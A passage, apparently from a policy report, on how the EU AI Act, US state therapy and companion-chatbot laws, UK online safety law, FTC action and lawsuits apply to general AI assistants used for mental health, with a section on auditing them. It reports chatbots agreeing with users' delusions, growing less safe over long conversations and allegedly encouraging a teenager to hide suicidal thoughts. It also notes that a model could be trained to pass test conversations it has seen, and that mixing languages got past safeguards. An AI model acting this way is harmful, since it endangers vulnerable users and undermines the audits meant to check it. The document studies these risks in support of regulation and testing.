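Under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot can meet the disclosure requirement by telling users at the start of each conversation that they are talking to an AI. The company may have to repeat the notice during continued use, particularly if the user is distressed or at risk of becoming emotionally attached. This is the part of the Act's guidance that deals most directly with emotional reliance, but it only requires companies to inform users.

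According to Healthcare in Europe, the Dresden researchers who want to regulate therapy-like chatbots as medical devices consider disclosure inadequate for vulnerable groups. They propose adding an independent "Guardian Angel" AI to detect dangerous conversations and direct users to help. Disclosure might fail for people like Maya's brother, who knew he was talking to a machine and may have trusted it more for that reason.

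### Businesses that build on a general model

Under Article 25, a business can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of someone else's system. For example, if Birch turns Alder's general-purpose system into a therapy chatbot for people with depression, and the result is a medical device that a notified body must assess, Birch takes on the provider's duties. Alder is no longer the provider of that system, but it keeps its duties for the underlying model.

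Birch could not meet its new duties without Alder's help, since it did not train the model. The July amendments specify what Alder owes it:

- technical documentation that is detailed enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- technical access for testing and validation.

A therapy chatbot's known failures might include agreeing with users' delusions in long conversations. A company that withholds the required help can now be fined.

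Alder can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That would be reasonable if Alder actually kept therapy companies from using the system. But if Alder put the restriction in its terms and kept selling access to Birch, Birch would have the duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

Another part of Article 25 limits this exception. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the exception does not mention this requirement. Birch would therefore be in a stronger position if it negotiated such an agreement before building its product.

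### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the model duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it uses these powers. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

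The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. This can include all the access the company's own employees have, and more, if the evaluation calls for it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This would be valuable in a mental health test, because the company could not train its model to pass test conversations it had not seen. When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

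These powers are strong, but the Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. The dispute over mental health therefore affects enforcement. If reinforcing delusions is not a systemic risk, the Commission will find it harder to justify an evaluation that looks for it.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply or reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only with initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. It can also fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

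### Who supervises the assistant

Supervision of the assistant itself depends on who made the model and whether the product is a medical device.

| Product | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Alder's general assistant, built on Alder's own model | AI Office |
| The same assistant, if it is a medical device | National authority |
| ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Birch Therapist, built on Alder's model | National authority |

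Since July 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised most assistants whose maker also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Systems related to medical devices are an exception, so classifying Alder's assistant as a medical device would also change who supervises it under the AI Act.

ChatGPT is in a different position because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law. The designation came on 31 August 2026, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports, and was the first for a generative AI service, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms and search engines, and that rule has no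 exception for medical devices. On the wording of the AI Act, the AI Office would therefore keep supervising ChatGPT even if it turned out to be a medical device, while national authorities enforced the MDR.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its assistant and order it to preserve data. It can act on complaints from members of the public who live in the EU. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and the AI Office must reply within four months. A company that breaks the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

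An order to preserve data could stop Alder from deleting the conversations Maya is complaining about. But the AI Office may only use information it collects with these powers for the purposes of the AI Act. If the conversations suggested that Alder's assistant was an unregistered medical device, a national device authority would probably have to obtain them from Alder under its own powers.

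## Rules that apply whether or not a chatbot is a medical device

A company whose chatbot falls outside device law still has to follow other rules. Some US states restrict who may offer therapy, and others regulate chatbots that behave like companions or talk to children. Online safety and consumer law govern how a company treats its users, and people who are harmed can sue. Several of these rules could apply to Alder, whose assistant sometimes teaches breathing exercises to people with panic attacks, even if it never makes a health claim.

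### Offering therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI therapy in 2025. Illinois and Nevada ban some products outright, while Utah allows them under conditions.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Providing, advertising or offering therapy without a licensed professional | Claiming that AI can provide professional care, or programming it specifically to do so | Therapy-like conversation, if the company claims or a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can help with a mental health condition |
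| Main exemption | Public self-help and educational material that does not purport to offer therapy | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care | Chatbots that only give scripted output or connect people with a human therapist |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Teaching someone to breathe through a panic attack arguably improves their mental health, so it could count as therapy. The ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, so Alder can't avoid it just by making no health claims.

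Alder's best defence is the exemption for self-help materials and educational resources. A regulator could answer that legislators had books and worksheets in mind, and that an assistant that agrees to act as someone's therapist does purport to offer therapy. Ordinary coping advice is probably exempt, but Alder would be wise to train its assistant to refuse the role of therapist. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If each conversation did, a thousand conversations could cost Alder up to $10 million.

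Nevada's law is narrower. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Birch Therapist, which the start-up Birch built on Alder's model, would clearly break this rule. Alder's assistant probably would not, because Alder built it for almost any task, even if it also trained the model to handle mental health conversations safely.

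Nevada also bans claims, including implied ones, that an AI system can provide professional care or is a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The ban covers the chatbot's replies, but only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed them. A single reply of "I'm your therapist" might not violate it, but a company that knew its chatbot often wrote this and did nothing would have a weaker defence. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) adds that practising some professions without a licence is already a crime in Nevada.

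Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A general assistant can comply without changing its advice, as long as it never claims to be licensed.

The Illinois and Nevada laws also restrict therapists. In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, and in Nevada a provider may use AI only for administrative support. A psychologist in either state therefore can't ask a patient to practise with a chatbot between sessions and then review the conversations, but the same patient can talk to ChatGPT alone. The FDA's advisers were more comfortable with products that involve a clinician, so these laws block a safer use of chatbots than the one they allow.

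Utah's definition is the most likely of the three to cover a general assistant. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, and that "a reasonable person would believe" can provide therapy or help manage or treat a mental health condition. A chatbot can meet this definition even if the company never claimed it could do these things. Many people already ask general assistants for coping advice, so the belief is hard to call unreasonable. Alder could reply that the definition describes a product, and that a product used mostly for emails and code isn't a mental health chatbot just because some conversations resemble therapy.

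If Utah's law did apply, Alder would have to tell users that the assistant is AI before they first use it, again after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Alder could not sell what users type, or use it to choose which adverts to show them. These protections are useful to someone who has confided in a chatbot, but they don't make its replies safer.

Utah gives companies an incentive to improve their chatbots' replies. A company that the state accuses of practising therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harmful conversations and how the company tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must ensure that using the chatbot is no riskier than seeing a licensed therapist.

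That is a demanding standard, and nobody has shown that a general assistant meets it. But the policy is optional, the company runs the tests itself, and the defence does not cover breaches of Utah's privacy, advertising and disclosure rules.

### Behaving like a companion

Another group of state laws regulates "companion chatbots" and requires them to respond to suicidal users. Whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion chatbot depends heavily on each law's wording.

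The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has a broad definition. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that people use "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks how they are coping seems to meet the definition, and it isn't used only for productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns in its commentary *California Companion Chatbot Bill* that SB 243 may affect chatbots that their makers did not design purely for social interaction.

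Alder has a better chance of falling outside New York's definition. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship. To be covered, a system must do this by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. Alder could rely on that exclusion if its adverts are mostly about work, but less easily if they show people confiding in the assistant. The assistant would also come closer to the definition if it began messaging users each morning to ask how they felt.

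New York and California both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which includes referring them to a crisis service. According to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026), New York operators must also tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors.

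The California and New York laws differ mainly in enforcement. A Californian injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

By June 2026 eleven states had chatbot laws of this kind: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes them as broadly similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year, so more states may adopt such laws.

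The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, and both let individuals sue. Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation. In Washington, a court can award up to three times the actual damages, capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, and IAPP's *A view from DC* argues that a company could fall under it just by making a customer chatbot friendlier to build brand loyalty.

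All of these laws require a crisis protocol, but only for some crises. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the protocols cover suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Georgia and Washington add self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island add threats to other people. MultiState mentions no state whose protocol covers delusions or mania, so Maya's brother might never have triggered one.

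The referral duty also adds little to what chatbots already do, since nearly all those tested by Nepal and colleagues immediately recommended outside help. SB 243 does not specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses that help. But it requires the protocol to prevent harmful content about suicide, so an operator would probably still be in breach if its chatbot recommended a crisis line and then discussed methods.

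From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state will publish the data. The number of referrals, like a raw count of incidents, will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports more may have more users, detect distress more reliably or refer more people who are not in crisis.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. The committee analysis in California Legislature's *SB 243* shows that this version would have required operators to count the times they detected suicidal thoughts and the times the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits. The legislature dropped all three requirements from the final text.

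### Talking to children

California restored some of this for children in September 2026 through Adam's Law (SB 1119). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either work out every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. For a general assistant, this affects adults too. Alder would have to check the age of someone who only wants to discuss their insomnia, or give them the version designed for a 13-year-old. Age checks may put off people who value a chatbot because they can talk to it anonymously.

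A California law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires mental health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). An alert could save the life of a teenager who has told nobody else, but it could also endanger one whose distress comes from abuse at home. Some teenagers will also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. Lecher notes that OpenAI supported the bill, which suggests the company thinks it can accept these duties.

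Adam's Law also comes closer than any other state law to requiring safety work before release. From July 2027, a company must carry out and document a comprehensive risk assessment before it offers a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot in California, according to the June text in CalMatters' *SB 1119*. Brinsa (2026) confirms in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that the signed law kept this requirement. It matters that the law covers modifications, because a new model can respond worse than the old one.

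Companies must repeat the assessment every year and submit to an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audit reports are confidential, so parents can't use them to choose between chatbots. A spring 2026 version of the bill would also have required the attorney general to set standards for auditors' independence and open a channel for public complaints by January 2028 (California Legislature's *SB 1119*). Families like Maya's could use such a channel to report harm without first deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device.

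However, the assessment concerns only the safety of children, and a company can document a risk without proving that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The bill's sponsors did consider problems other than suicide. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) listed sycophancy and isolation among those that companies would have to take measures to prevent. Companies could choose to use a sycophancy test designed for teenagers to check how an assistant responds to adults with delusions as well.

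### The federal effort to override state laws

The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had mostly kept regulating AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

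In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws on AI development, so whether a chatbot law stays in force could depend on whether it regulates development. Requiring companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line regulates how they run a service, and banning unlicensed therapy regulates a profession. The duty in Adam's Law to assess a new model before release is closer to regulating development, so the most preventive part of that law may also be the most likely to be overridden.

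Child safety laws have some political protection because the executive order told officials to leave them out of a proposal for overriding state laws. Laws that protect adults, such as those on AI therapy, have no such exemption. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, and a court fight over Colorado's AI law was under way, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

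### Running an online service in the UK

Britain has no equivalent of the state therapy laws. Its main rules for online services are in the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Parliament designed the act for social media and search engines. It covers services where users can encounter content that other users have posted, and services that search more than one website or database. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that this includes sites where people publish chatbots for others to use, and an assistant's web search. The act does not cover a private conversation with an assistant that neither searches the web nor shares content with other users. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a crisis line may therefore have the act's protection if ChatGPT searches the web, but not if it answers from what it learned in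 training.

In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the act's duties on illegal content. Those duties require providers to assess the risk that their service will expose people to such content and to take proportionate steps to prevent it. Encouraging or assisting suicide is one of the act's priority offences.

It is less clear how well these duties apply to a chatbot. The suicide offence requires intention, and a chatbot has none in the legal sense. For content a bot produces, the relevant mental state under the act is that of the person who controls the bot. OpenAI plainly does not intend ChatGPT to encourage suicide, so a company could argue that even a reply that does so is not illegal content. Ofcom or Parliament would have to address that argument before the extension could reliably protect suicidal users.

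Most other bad mental health advice given to adults is legal. No criminal offence covers agreeing with someone that their neighbours are sending coded messages, or suggesting that they stop taking an antidepressant. Services likely to attract children must also protect them from legal content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Children using private chatbots would not get this protection if the government extended only the illegal content duties to those chatbots.

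The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess their own risks, and it lets Ofcom demand information and require a report from a skilled person. Ofcom does not approve services before launch, and companies do not have to show it that their chatbots respond well to someone in distress. MPs have called for chatbots to undergo safety testing, which would go further than the act does.

### Treating consumers unfairly

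The FTC's two tests, deception and unfairness, do not depend on what a chatbot is for. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. If Alder advertised that its assistant relieves anxiety, the FTC would expect sound scientific evidence for the claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

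Unfairness is the more useful argument against a general assistant that makes no claims. The FTC could argue that a person with psychosis can't reasonably avoid being harmed by a chatbot that endorses their delusions, because the illness affects their ability to recognise what is happening. Alder would reply that the assistant helps millions of people, and that its warmth comforts many users even though it harms a few. To weigh the harms against the benefits, the FTC would need figures that only the companies could supply.

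In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor the effects on children and teenagers of chatbots that act as companions. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC then took the more serious step of subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, which it confirmed in October 2026. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, which could include mental health but are much broader. Such investigations often end in a settlement that binds the company for years, and the FTC could use one to require regular outside assessments, as it has done with other companies over privacy. For now, the subpoenas show that the agency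 thinks it has authority over general assistants, but not that it has found a violation.

### Lawsuits in the US

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and conversations that no regulator has seen. The families of people who died by suicide have brought the best-known cases.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

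The distinction between design defects and ideas will matter for general assistants. A missing age check or a memory feature that encourages dependence looks like a design defect, while a single sentence of bad advice looks more like an idea. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it appears only in what a chatbot writes but results from how the company trained it.

The ruling was preliminary, and the case never reached a jury. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The settlements spared the families a long trial but left other courts without a final decision on whether a chatbot is a product.

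Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks, court filings allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. The Office of Senator Padilla attributes his death to "coaching by ChatGPT". OpenAI disputes this, and answered in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

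Both figures could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still do harm in its other messages. Most state companion chatbot laws treat referrals as an adequate safeguard, and the case could test whether they are.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned deaths by suicide. In the other three, the users survived and claimed that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or caused other psychological harm. A month later, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia about her. These cases are closer to that of Maya's brother and raise the same difficulty in proving cause. Since January 2026, however, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

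### Product liability in the EU and UK

The EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, will apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and it covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A substantially modified product can count as a new one, so an older assistant may come under the directive once its maker replaces the model.

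A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Device law depends instead on what the manufacturer intended. Alder can avoid the MDR because it never intended its assistant for people with a mental illness, but it can hardly deny foreseeing that they would use it.

Suppose Maya's brother lives in Germany and develops psychosis, a medically recognised condition, after using a version released in 2027. He would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused or worsened his illness. If he presents a plausible case, the court can order Alder to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results. If Alder refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical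 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that either is likely.

Alder's best argument is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The CJEU held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the bad advice was a service separate from the printed page. Alder could argue that its assistant's replies are also just advice. But a tendency to agree with delusions comes from how the software works and recurs across thousands of conversations, unlike an editor's mistake in one article. Maya's brother would have a stronger case if he argued that this tendency, rather than any one reply, is the defect.

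The directive also covers defective components. If Birch Therapist harmed someone because of a fault in Alder's model, that person could claim against both companies, even though device law would treat only Birch as the manufacturer.

British law offers much less. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new product safety rules, but it defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers could use it to regulate the software in a talking toy, but not a chatbot that people open in a browser. A separate law on compensation, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether software supplied by itself qualifies. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that act. Until Parliament changes it, someone in Maya's position in England would probably have to prove negligence, which means showing that Alder failed to take reasonable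 care, not just that its assistant was unsafe.

### What remains uncovered

These rules give users of general assistants some protection that device law does not. A suicidal user in New York should get a referral to a crisis service if the assistant counts as a companion, and a child in California will get considerably more protection. In several states, chatbots may not pose as therapists. After serious harm, a court can look at conversations and internal tests that a device regulator would have trouble obtaining, and large damages may deter a company more than a fine of $2,500.

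Adults with delusions, mania or a growing dependence on a chatbot have much weaker protection, because most of the specific duties concern suicide, self-harm or children. Liability can cover these harms, but only after someone has been hurt, and only if they can afford to sue and can prove what caused the illness. If the case settles privately, other users learn little about the fault in the chatbot.

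None of these rules requires a company to prove to an independent party that its assistant is safe for mental health use before adults can talk to it. Adam's Law requires an assessment before release, but its purpose is to protect children. Utah describes the right kind of testing but makes it optional. Companies also don't have to show that their assistants help people, as the maker of a treatment would. Alder could meet every duty described here and still not know whether its assistant helps or harms people who have panic attacks.

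## How an audit of a chatbot's mental health use would work

A sector audit is a repeated, independent check of how a general assistant performs in one field. In a mental health audit, the auditor would hold thousands of test conversations with the assistant, score its replies, compare the results with how people use it, and publish the results. The auditor would repeat these steps after each major update. The audit could go ahead without anyone first deciding whether the assistant is a medical device. Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately, and their studies suggest how an audit of Alder's assistant could work and where it could go wrong.

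### Choosing what to test

An auditor first has to decide which uses and groups of people to cover. An audit limited to suicidal crises would have missed what happened to Maya's brother. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan, to make 30 profiles of simulated users. Both the vulnerability and what the user wanted affected how worrying the replies were. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less worrying replies than the others, except when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with something risky.

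The auditor also needs cases in which little is wrong. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) included a person under ordinary stress and another whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. An assistant that sent everyone to a psychiatrist could do well in an audit of emergencies alone but would do badly on these two cases.

Results can also differ between groups of users. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) suggests comparing how often each group receives unsafe guidance, and deciding in advance how large a gap should trigger an investigation. One reason to compare groups is that safeguards can depend on the language users write in. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which mixing languages in a message raised the success rate of attacks on models' safeguards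 from 9% to 69%.

Clinicians should write the scenarios with people who have had mental health problems, because clinicians know the warning signs and people with lived experience know what they would type to a chatbot. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) drew on material from people with lived experience and varied 122 details, including the person's history and how openly they talk about it. Suhas and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their assessment without service users.

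A scenario based on Maya's brother might open with him asking whether neighbours can interfere with a phone signal. By the sixth message he mentions that he has hardly slept, and by the fifteenth that he has stopped taking his tablets. Before the test, the auditor would write down what counts as a failure, such as the chatbot agreeing that the neighbours are sending him messages or ignoring that he has stopped his tablets.

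### Running and scoring the conversations

Single questions are easy to repeat and suit factual matters, such as whether it is safe to stop an antidepressant suddenly. They can't be used to test how a chatbot behaves after an hour with the same person. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards work less well in long conversations, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

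Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. The replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, and the increase was steepest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The replies that followed were also safer, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. The chatbots they tested are now old, but an auditor can use the same method to find the point at which a conversation starts to go wrong.

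K-Bench, published in September 2026, is the strongest current benchmark for long conversations because it compares many models and clinicians checked its scoring. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, all on the same 200 cases. Of these cases, 160 involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes in combination, and 40 involved no risk. GPT-4o simulated the patient for up to 20 turns and also scored the replies against a 47-part rubric. Six clinicians rated 151 of the conversations, and the AI judge matched their consensus on 94.2% of the items.

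GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11. The weakest configuration scored 52.39 on risk. The differences came mainly from whether a chatbot asked enough questions to understand the danger. Scores for this averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, while scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8. A chatbot could therefore sound supportive and make few obvious mistakes without learning whether the person had a plan to end their life. An auditor who published only an overall score would hide this, since the leading configurations were 0.01 points apart.

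K-Bench does not score psychosis or mania as separate risks, so a good score would be weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to Maya's brother. It also measures how well a chatbot follows the rubric, not whether people get better or seek help. One of its two lead authors works for Kivira Health, a British company, and another author has since moved to OpenAI, whose models the benchmark ranks. An official audit would need stricter rules on such ties.

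### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

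That is less reassuring when applied to a very large number of people. At OpenAI's rates, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If Alder's assistant had as many such users, and each had one such conversation, the limits would be as follows.

| Independent trials with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Most people affected per week |
|---|---|---|
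| 160 | 1.9% | About 25,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,350 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 135 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 14 |

The last column shows the most harm the test cannot rule out, though the true number could be zero. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise this upper limit to about 0.16%, or roughly 2,100 people a week.

The calculation depends on the trials being independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. A chatbot that misses a veiled reference to suicide once will probably miss it again, and if it catches the reference the first time, another 99 runs add little information. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of profile and chatbot three times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean that the repeats always received identical scores.

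Suppose the auditor reaches 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.75, the divisor is 75.25, so the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 40 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 7%, or roughly 100,000 people a week. This is only an illustration, because the 0.75 describes scores on a ten-point scale across several chatbots, and rare failures of one chatbot may cluster differently. Still, the auditor would learn far more from 3,000 different scenarios than from 30 repeated 100 times each, provided the scenarios differ in more than the user's name and age.

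The limit also holds only if the judge notices every failure. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit after 3,000 trials with no detected failures is 0.125%. An auditor also cannot multiply the failure rate in a deliberately hostile test by the number of real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to try to draw out unsafe replies. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet them.

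### When experts disagree

Clinicians may not agree on which replies are failures. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists the same instructions and asked them to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

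Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, not because they were careless. Some put safety first, some stressed keeping the person engaged, and others gave more weight to culture. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 out of 5 because it delays an emergency referral, and another gives it 5 because it keeps a frightened person talking, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

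The clinicians who rated K-Bench conversations seem to have done much better, agreeing with one another on 89.4% of items. Many K-Bench items are narrower than an overall judgement of quality, which probably helped. But simple percentages can overstate agreement when nearly every answer is the same. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, people who checked whether a reply recommended professional help agreed 77% of the time, but scored only 0.39 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

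Using AI judges does not remove the problem. Suhas and colleagues asked several models whether the same replies were therapeutically appropriate. The average scores were 0.52 out of 1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.90 from GPT-5.4. In *PatientAct* (2026), a study of simulated therapy clients, an AI judge ranked the simulations differently from human raters.

An auditor could reduce these disagreements by separating observations from opinions. Raters can usually agree on whether the chatbot asked about a suicide plan, even if they disagree on whether it should have asked again. The auditor could publish the spread of opinions on the second question, and automatically fail only replies that clinicians of every school are likely to reject, such as one that explains a suicide method to someone who intends to use it.

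Flathers and colleagues avoided the disagreement by not defining right answers. They wrote 19 cases in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Each version had five questions, one open and four about a particular kind of treatment. They gave every combination to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 replies, and recorded which treatments the models recommended.

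The models gave different advice depending on who seemed to be asking. In answer to the open question, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to relatives and 18% of replies to patients. Some of this caution may be sensible, since the drug can be dangerous for people with similar symptoms but a different condition. The comparison is also imperfect, because the clinicians' versions of the question always named the condition, while most of the patients' versions described only symptoms.

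This kind of audit can reveal unexplained differences and record what models recommend before companies withdraw those models. It could also show whether commercial interests were starting to influence the advice. When asked about apps for someone under ordinary stress, models recommended Headspace in 84% of replies, although the study cannot show why. A regulator cannot use this kind of audit to determine whether Alder's assistant is safe.

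### When caution does harm

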